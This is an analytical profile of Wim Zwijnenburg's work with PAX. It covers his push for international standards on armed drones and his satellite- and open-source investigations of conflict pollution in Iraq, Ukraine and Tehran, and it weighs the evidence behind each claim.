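| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, with looser rules for smaller ones | Voluntary, with 35 members; China and Israel are outside |
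| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Listed weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses | Voluntary; China, Iran and Israel are outside |
| EU Common Position (2008) | Military exports, including drones; governments must consider the buyer's conduct | Applies only to EU members |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Transfers of conventional weapons, including armed drones | Binds only the states that join |

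Zwijnenburg is most concerned about drones that fall outside these lists. An armed group can buy a commercial drone and fit it with explosives, or build its own from motors and electronics imported for a supposedly civilian purpose. PAX's *Armed drones*, a programme page with Zwijnenburg as its contact, says that existing export controls do not cover such drones.

This is slightly overstated. *Violent Skies* explains that the Wassenaar and EU lists do include certain dual-use technologies for uncrewed systems. The problem is ordinary parts that fall below the lists' technical thresholds and have a huge legitimate market. The page also calls the Arms Trade Treaty a voluntary regime, although it is legally binding on its members.

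Rob Hunter-Perkins of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, reported similar findings at a UN event in October 2023, summarised in PAX's *In the crosshairs?* (2023). He said armed groups get their drones and components mainly from commercial sources and still use them mostly for surveillance, though more groups may become able to attack with them.

Export controls, however strict, do not cover drones that a country builds for its own use. At the Geneva roundtable on Africa, the recommendations to Nigeria included making drones domestically to save money. Human Rights Watch has documented numerous civilian deaths from Nigerian air force drone strikes, and domestically made drones could cause more. Rules on how drones are used would apply regardless of where they were made.

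### Three ways to write the rules

Zwijnenburg wants states to negotiate standards on the transfer and use of armed drones, in a process open to all states. At the 2023 event he asked governments to state when they think they may lawfully kill with a drone outside an armed conflict, and to close the gap between commercial, dual-use and military technology. The Geneva report, which he co-wrote, recommends that states publish their rules for drone strikes, investigate every allegation of unlawful death or civilian harm, and give victims access to courts and reparation. It also recommends that they refuse to supply data or logistics for unlawful strikes, and use the same drone categories across export regimes.

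In October 2016 the United States issued a joint declaration on the export and subsequent use of armed drones, supported by 54 countries by PAX's count. Unlike most export regimes, the declaration dealt with both sale and use. But it was a political text, and *Armed drones* (2017), a briefing by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, says it contained no commitments, only a resolution to "continue discussions". States and experts worried that it was weaker than America's own rules and might undermine governments' existing obligations.

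A smaller group of states later drafted international standards, but the work stalled. Muñoz and colleagues date the stall to the first Trump administration, while PAX elsewhere blames a lack of consensus among states, including major producers and exporters. Speakers at a session in Geneva criticised the process for excluding civil society and ignoring the harm drones had already done. The session's recommendations still included reviving the declaration, which Nigeria, Mali, South Africa and the Seychelles had signed.

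Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued that the Arms Trade Treaty already applies to drones even though it does not mention them, according to an account by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The Expanding Use of Armed UAVs and the Need for International Standards* (2018). She warned that overlapping standards can leave states unsure which to follow, and proposed an inventory of good practice under the treaty.

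Her legal point is sound, and *Violent Skies* agrees with it. The treaty refers to the weapon categories of a UN register, which include both crewed and unmanned combat aircraft. A member may not approve a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians. In other cases, it must assess the risk of serious violations. These rules would apply to a sale like that of the Akincis to Egypt if the seller had joined the treaty. The treaty also covers parts, but only if the seller exports them in a form that allows the buyer to assemble a listed weapon. A shipment of hobby motors would probably not qualify, and the treaty does not regulate what a state does with drones it built itself.

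Stohl and Zwijnenburg therefore disagree mainly about whether the law is enough. For complete armed drones, the quicker route is to bring more states into the treaty and apply it strictly. The treaty offers little on strikes outside armed conflict, so Zwijnenburg's case for new standards is stronger there. However, opening talks could lower existing standards. Article 36 reports that speakers at a side event held by PAX and UNIDIR warned against this.

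It is unclear why a wider negotiation would succeed where a smaller one failed. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also lacked the major powers, but they banned a weapon outright, which made any use of it shameful. Standards that allow drones under certain conditions would leave users more room to claim that they comply. Zwijnenburg's proposal also clearly identifies the gap around civilian parts but does not explain how customs officers could tell a motor meant for a farmer from one meant for a militia.

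### Pressing the case at the UN

One of Zwijnenburg's roles was at the European Forum on Armed Drones, which PAX coordinated from 2015 to 2021. Its members worked for the rule of law, human rights and disarmament in drone policy. PAX lists these aims in its description of the forum but does not claim there that the forum changed any law.

Much of the lobbying took place around the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to UNRCPD's *Discussing Drones at the UN Headquarters* (2015), the committee had its first side event on drones on 23 October 2015. A year later, twelve days after the joint declaration, the Netherlands and PAX jointly held another. UNODA reported that the Dutch ambassador, Henk Cor van der Kwast, wanted to build on the declaration without duplicating the Wassenaar Arrangement. Zwijnenburg asked states to clarify how the law applies to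 targeted killings.

The two continued to work together. In 2018 they organised an event with UNIDIR, Stimson and Germany, at which the next Dutch ambassador, Robbert Gabriëlse, said that future standards should cover proper use and notification. In 2020 Zwijnenburg called states "too passive" in a PAX press statement on *Violent Skies*. At the 2023 event, again held with UNIDIR and Stimson, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch explained that agreement was so hard because drones had become an instrument of geopolitical power and there were many kinds. Russia's representative then used the right of reply to object to his remarks about Iranian drones in Ukraine.

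Portugal took the lead among governments. It told the 2023 meeting that it was ready to facilitate talks, and in January 2024 it organised a discussion with Costa Rica, Cabo Verde and the UN disarmament office, as UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* records. That October it spoke for a core group of countries about armed drones built from commercial parts, according to the United Nations' *Military Application of Emerging Technologies Outpacing Norms Against Misuse*. The group planned to submit a General Assembly resolution, but PAX's *Why Drones Need to be Part of the UN Disarmament Debate* says the initiative has been postponed. None of these accounts credits Zwijnenburg or PAX with Portugal's decision to act.

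On 17 October 2025 his colleague Roos Boer told the First Committee, on behalf of 19 organisations, that there was still no international framework for armed drones. PAX's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2025) cites the more than 6,000 Shahed drones that Russia launched into Ukraine in July 2025 alone, and drone strikes on displacement camps in Sudan. It asks for binding standards, whereas Zwijnenburg had asked in 2023 for "robust, progressive and implementable" ones. On dual-use parts, it asks states only to "explore multilateral approaches". No record has turned up of states agreeing on an international framework since Boer's speech.

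## Investigating the environmental damage of war

Zwijnenburg also uses satellite images and videos from war zones to trace conflict pollution, which is contamination of air, soil or water caused by fighting, such as smoke from a bombed oil depot. PAX says its environmental work began in 2010 in Iraq, where he also studied depleted uranium. When PAX won an award for this work in 2017, he recalled seeing in Iraq "how little help the affected communities were getting". He said this had led him to work with humanitarian organisations on a better response.

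### Pollution as harm to civilians

A bombed refinery can keep harming people long after the fire is out, because soot settles on fields and oil seeps into drinking water. Yet it is hard to get attention and money for this problem. Zwijnenburg told the news site The Globe Post that pollution is "less visual than a blown off leg". He wants governments and the UN to treat clean air, water and soil as part of protecting civilians in war.

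His argument is best supported where an attack cuts off basic services. When a power station fails, water pumps and sewage works stop too, and disease spreads. *Risks and impacts from attacks on energy infrastructure in Ukraine* (Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg, 2022) cites a UNICEF finding that children under 15 in countries at war are almost three times more likely to die of diarrhoeal diseases linked to unsafe water and sanitation than of direct violence. This is a strong reason to spare power and water plants, but it is not evidence about the harm from toxic chemicals, whose effects are slower and much harder to trace.

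The law of war requires armed forces to consider any environmental damage they can reasonably foresee and to take feasible precautions against it, and prohibits them from causing excessive damage. In *Data-driven environmental decision-making and action in armed conflict* (2021), an article for the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Zwijnenburg argues that such damage is "more foreseeable than ever before" because military planners can see the same satellite data as aid workers.

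This makes ignorance a poor excuse, but a court deciding whether a particular strike was unlawful would still have to weigh the damage against the military advantage, which outsiders rarely know. The argument requires less evidence than a claim for compensation, because a planner needs only a sound estimate of the risk before an attack, while a sick person seeking damages has to show what they were exposed to and that it made them ill.

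### From a strike report to a likely pollutant

PAX began collecting data on conflict pollution in Syria in 2015. Its researchers gather reports of strikes from news media and from Facebook, Twitter and Telegram, and work out where each photo or video comes from. They then search satellite images for burn marks, craters, smoke or spilled oil. NASA and the European Space Agency publish free images, and PAX uses commercial ones for finer detail. Much of the verification method comes from Bellingcat, an open-source research collective to which Zwijnenburg has long contributed.

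The researchers then infer what a site contains from what facilities of that type usually hold. A power station, for instance, may hold heavy fuel oil, asbestos and PCBs, which are toxic compounds found in old transformers and linked to cancer. To judge the risk to people nearby, PAX combined its strike data with the Flash Environmental Assessment Tool, which experts had developed to assess chemical hazards after natural disasters.

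Finally, someone has to visit the site, if the fighting allows it. In an article for New Security Beat, Zwijnenburg describes visiting a phenol factory in eastern Ukraine with a Dutch journalist, after research for Bellingcat had identified it as a potential danger. He says in the ICRC article that UN organisations soon used this kind of assessment during the battle of Mosul, and that humanitarian organisations explored using it for shelled industrial sites in eastern Ukraine.

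He acknowledges that clouds block satellite images and that some damage is invisible from space, so researchers also need local sources and checks on the ground. They have the most difficulty establishing how much of a pollutant reached people. A storage tank may have been empty when the missile hit. If it was full, researchers need to know how much escaped, what people breathed or drank, and for how long. To link an illness to that dose, they also need medical records and a comparison group, which were also missing in the dispute over depleted uranium.

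The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, assesses the risk of harm separately from the harm itself. In Bellingcat's *Studying Conflict's Impact on the Environment* (2025), a CEOBS scientist explained that the charity gives each verified incident a risk score based on the type of facility, its surroundings and the scale of the event. CEOBS investigates the actual harm only for the highest-risk incidents.

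### Oil fires in northern Iraq

By September 2016, Islamic State fighters retreating from the oil town of Qayyarah had set 20 wells alight. Mines and booby traps slowed the firefighters, who put out the last well at the end of March 2017. Some wells had burned for nine months. Thousands of residents, and more than 35,000 displaced people in nearby camps, lived under the smoke. Zwijnenburg went there in January 2017 and photographed soot-covered sheep grazing beside a burning well.

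Zwijnenburg and Postma (2017), in *Living under a black sky*, combined field visits with satellite images, social media and the work of UN agencies. For example, they spotted a dark line about 11 km long on a European Space Agency image of the Hamrin hills. Contacts nearby of Iraq Oil Report, a specialist news service, supplied footage of crude oil flowing over farmland. Together, the image and footage leave little doubt that the line was spilled oil, though Zwijnenburg and Postma wanted further checks on the ground to judge its effects.

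They also counted more than 1,600 makeshift oil refineries in 20 clusters in northern Iraq. In north-eastern Syria, PAX had identified at least 20,000 in 2016, and by late 2017 the estimate was over 50,000. Workers there, many of them children, boiled crude oil in the open and breathed the fumes. Researchers can count refineries in satellite images, but the evidence of illness among Syrian workers was anecdotal.

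The clearest human toll in *Living under a black sky* is from another fire, at the Mishraq plant near Mosul, where Islamic State set sulphur stocks alight in 2016. The fumes put more than 1,000 people in hospital, 20 of whom died. The Globe Post later wrote that a PAX survey in Qayyarah had found about 1,000 people treated for respiratory problems. It probably confused the survey's findings with the Mishraq figure, because the survey covered only 21 people.

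Those 21 were women aged 18 to 35. The UN Development Programme and PAX's local partner, the Al Tahreer Association for Development, interviewed them in two groups. The women described breathing problems, dead livestock and treatment they could not afford, and asked for health monitoring and a clean-up. One said that gene mutations would cause more birth defects. Zwijnenburg and Postma rightly present these accounts as perceptions. The interviews are good evidence of what worried the women and what help they wanted, but such a small group of young women cannot show how common any illness was.

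Zwijnenburg told The Globe Post that nobody knew how the smoke had affected the people beneath it. PAX's *Gasping for Air* (2025) lists conflict as one of six major sources of air pollution in Iraq, alongside the oil and gas industry, power generation and motor vehicles. A doctor in Qayyarah therefore could not assume that the burning wells had caused a patient's cough.

Zwijnenburg and Postma asked other states to fund a full environmental assessment and the Iraqi government to pay for health care and clean-up. They estimated that cleaning up the oil fields would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is little more than a guess, since they based it on a single spill in Israel for which estimates ranged from $4.4 million to $130 million. In Quartz's *ISIL is lighting oil wells on fire as they retreat*, Zwijnenburg said there was virtually no international money for the work. UNEP did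 later take samples around Qayyarah, work that remote monitoring cannot replace.

### Ukraine's power plants and substations

For the December 2022 alert on Ukraine, Zwijnenburg worked with Iryna Nikolaieva and the Centre for Information Resilience, which monitors the war and helped to verify incidents. They recorded 213 reported incidents at energy sites between February and November 2022 and verified 63 of them. The researchers could check satellite images only where suitable ones existed, so the figure of 63 is best read as a minimum.

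PAX garbled these numbers in its news item *Russia bombing Ukraine into a cold and dark Christmas*, writing that Russia had damaged over 213 power plants and more than 63 substations. Ukraine had only about 80 nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants. In the alert, Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg write that most of the verified incidents involved substations, but their table gives 22 for substations and 26 for thermal power plants.

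The researchers then trace the effects of one attack over more than 100 km. On 11 October, satellite images showed a large fire at the Dniprovska substation. The next day Energoatom, the state nuclear company, said missile damage to a substation in that region had left the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant without enough power. The plant's reactors need electricity for cooling even when shut down. Only one of its four main outside power lines still worked, and the plant had to switch to diesel generators. Energoatom had not named the substation, so the researchers identified it by its voltage, location and direct line to the plant. Satellite images also showed smoke coming from the generator buildings at various times.

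The company's statements and the images support each other, so this chain of events is well established. The evidence on pollution is weaker. One image shows an oil spill at the Vuhlehirska power plant, but for most sites the alert can only list what might have leaked. Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg acknowledge that open sources can help to identify and record damage, but that assessing it takes water and soil samples.

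They asked Ukraine's partners for spare parts, mobile generators, training in environmental monitoring, and ways to calculate the cost of the damage for claims in international courts. They also asked for air defence systems. This request is unusual in a pollution report from a peace organisation, but it follows from their argument, because intercepting a missile before it reaches a power station also prevents the pollution.

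### Smoke over Tehran

On 7 March 2026 Israel bombed four fuel depots in and around Tehran. The Israeli military said the depots supplied Iran's armed forces. Umud Shokri, an energy strategist in Washington, estimated that ordinary people accounted for perhaps 80% of the depots' use. His estimate appears in *The Noxious Smoke Enveloping Tehran*, which Zwijnenburg wrote with Ahmad Baydoun, Chris Osieck and Nilo Tabrizy for New Lines Magazine.

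The four found damage to at least 78 tanks, 51 of them at Shahr-e Rey in the south of the city. They left out tanks damaged by strikes in June 2025. To trace the smoke, they used HYSPLIT, an American model that calculates how wind carries particles. They ran it for the first 12 hours after the fires began, using winds at 300 to 800 metres, the height they expected the hot smoke to reach. The modelled plume extended over most of the city, and its direction matched satellite images and videos the team had located. For 11 March, when the smoke stayed lower, they used winds in the lowest 100 metres and again found a match.

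This is good evidence of where the smoke went. It gives no concentrations, because nobody outside knew what fuel was burning at each depot or how much. Residents described burning eyes, shortness of breath and black residue on cars and terraces. Their accounts are consistent with heavy smoke, but Tehran's air was already badly polluted, and a few anonymous interviews cannot show how many people fell ill. Kaveh Madani, a former Iranian environmental official who now directs a UN University institute, was more worried about what rain had washed into soil and water. He said those pollutants could reach people's food through irrigation, which a smoke model does not cover.

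### From Nairobi to the Security Council

Zwijnenburg took the Iraqi findings to the UN Environment Assembly, where governments set UNEP's priorities. In 2016 the assembly had adopted resolution 2/15 on protecting the environment in areas affected by armed conflict. A draft from that session reflected governments' caution by recalling an earlier decision that UNEP "should not become involved in conflict identification, prevention, or resolution".

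PAX presented *Living under a black sky* at the next session, in Nairobi in December 2017, while states were negotiating a resolution on conflict pollution. According to its *Iraqis fear conflict pollution will not be cleaned up*, PAX took part in the discussions through the Toxic Remnants of War Network, which it had helped to found. Doug Weir, who had edited the Iraq report, coordinated the network and wanted "clear commitments" from governments.

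Iraq tabled the resolution, and Ukraine and Norway co-sponsored it. States adopted the text, *Pollution mitigation and control in areas affected by armed conflict or terrorism*, by consensus as resolution 3/1. CEOBS's *UN passes first ever resolution on conflict pollution* calls it the first UN decision to address the topic in such detail. But the resolution only urges states to take "appropriate measures to minimize and control pollution", so a government can support it without changing how it fights. Iraq had its own reasons to raise the subject, and no source credits PAX or Zwijnenburg with the wording.

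In October 2018, PAX, CEOBS and the Zoï Environment Network sent UNEP a joint submission, *Towards a Pollution-Free Planet*, calling for policies to implement the resolution. The assembly passed another resolution on environmental damage in war in February 2024. In *Strengthening Environmental Resilience in Conflict Zones*, Fontaine treats the 2024 resolution as a turning point.

According to his ICRC profile, Zwijnenburg also contributed to advocacy at the UN Security Council. The progress he described there in 2021 consisted of open debates, briefings on countries such as Yemen, and Arria-formula meetings, which Council members convene informally. In the 2022 alert, he and Nikolaieva asked for a UN-wide agenda on environment, peace and security. It would cover preventing, monitoring and responding to damage, and including the environment in peacebuilding. They wanted it to complement existing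 Council agendas, such as the one on women, peace and security.

The argument behind these requests has gained support among other organisations. In an October 2026 report published with Article 36, CEOBS argues that fully protecting civilians requires fully protecting the environment they depend on, according to Planetary Security Initiative's *Addressing the environmental consequences of conflict, towards the full protection of civilians* (2026).

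### Two awards

Both awards associated with Zwijnenburg's environmental work went to PAX. He accepted the Green Star Award in Nairobi in September 2017, but UNEP's *Environmental heroes celebrated at the 2017 Green Star Awards* (2017) names PAX as the winner in the category for responding to environmental emergencies. UNEP, the UN's humanitarian office and Green Cross International give the award jointly. The Arab Reform Initiative profile is therefore misleading when it says he received the award for his own work.

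In 2023, PAX's Environment, Peace and Security Project, which Zwijnenburg led, shared the Al-Moumin Award, named after Iraq's first environment minister, with CEOBS. In *EnPAx Announces the Eighth Al-Moumin Award and Distinguished Lecture on Environmental Peacebuilding* (2023), the Environmental Peacebuilding Association praised the two organisations for measuring effects such as pollution rates, greenhouse gas emissions and species populations. PAX's Iraq and Ukraine reports mostly count damaged sites and estimate risks, so that description does not fit them well.
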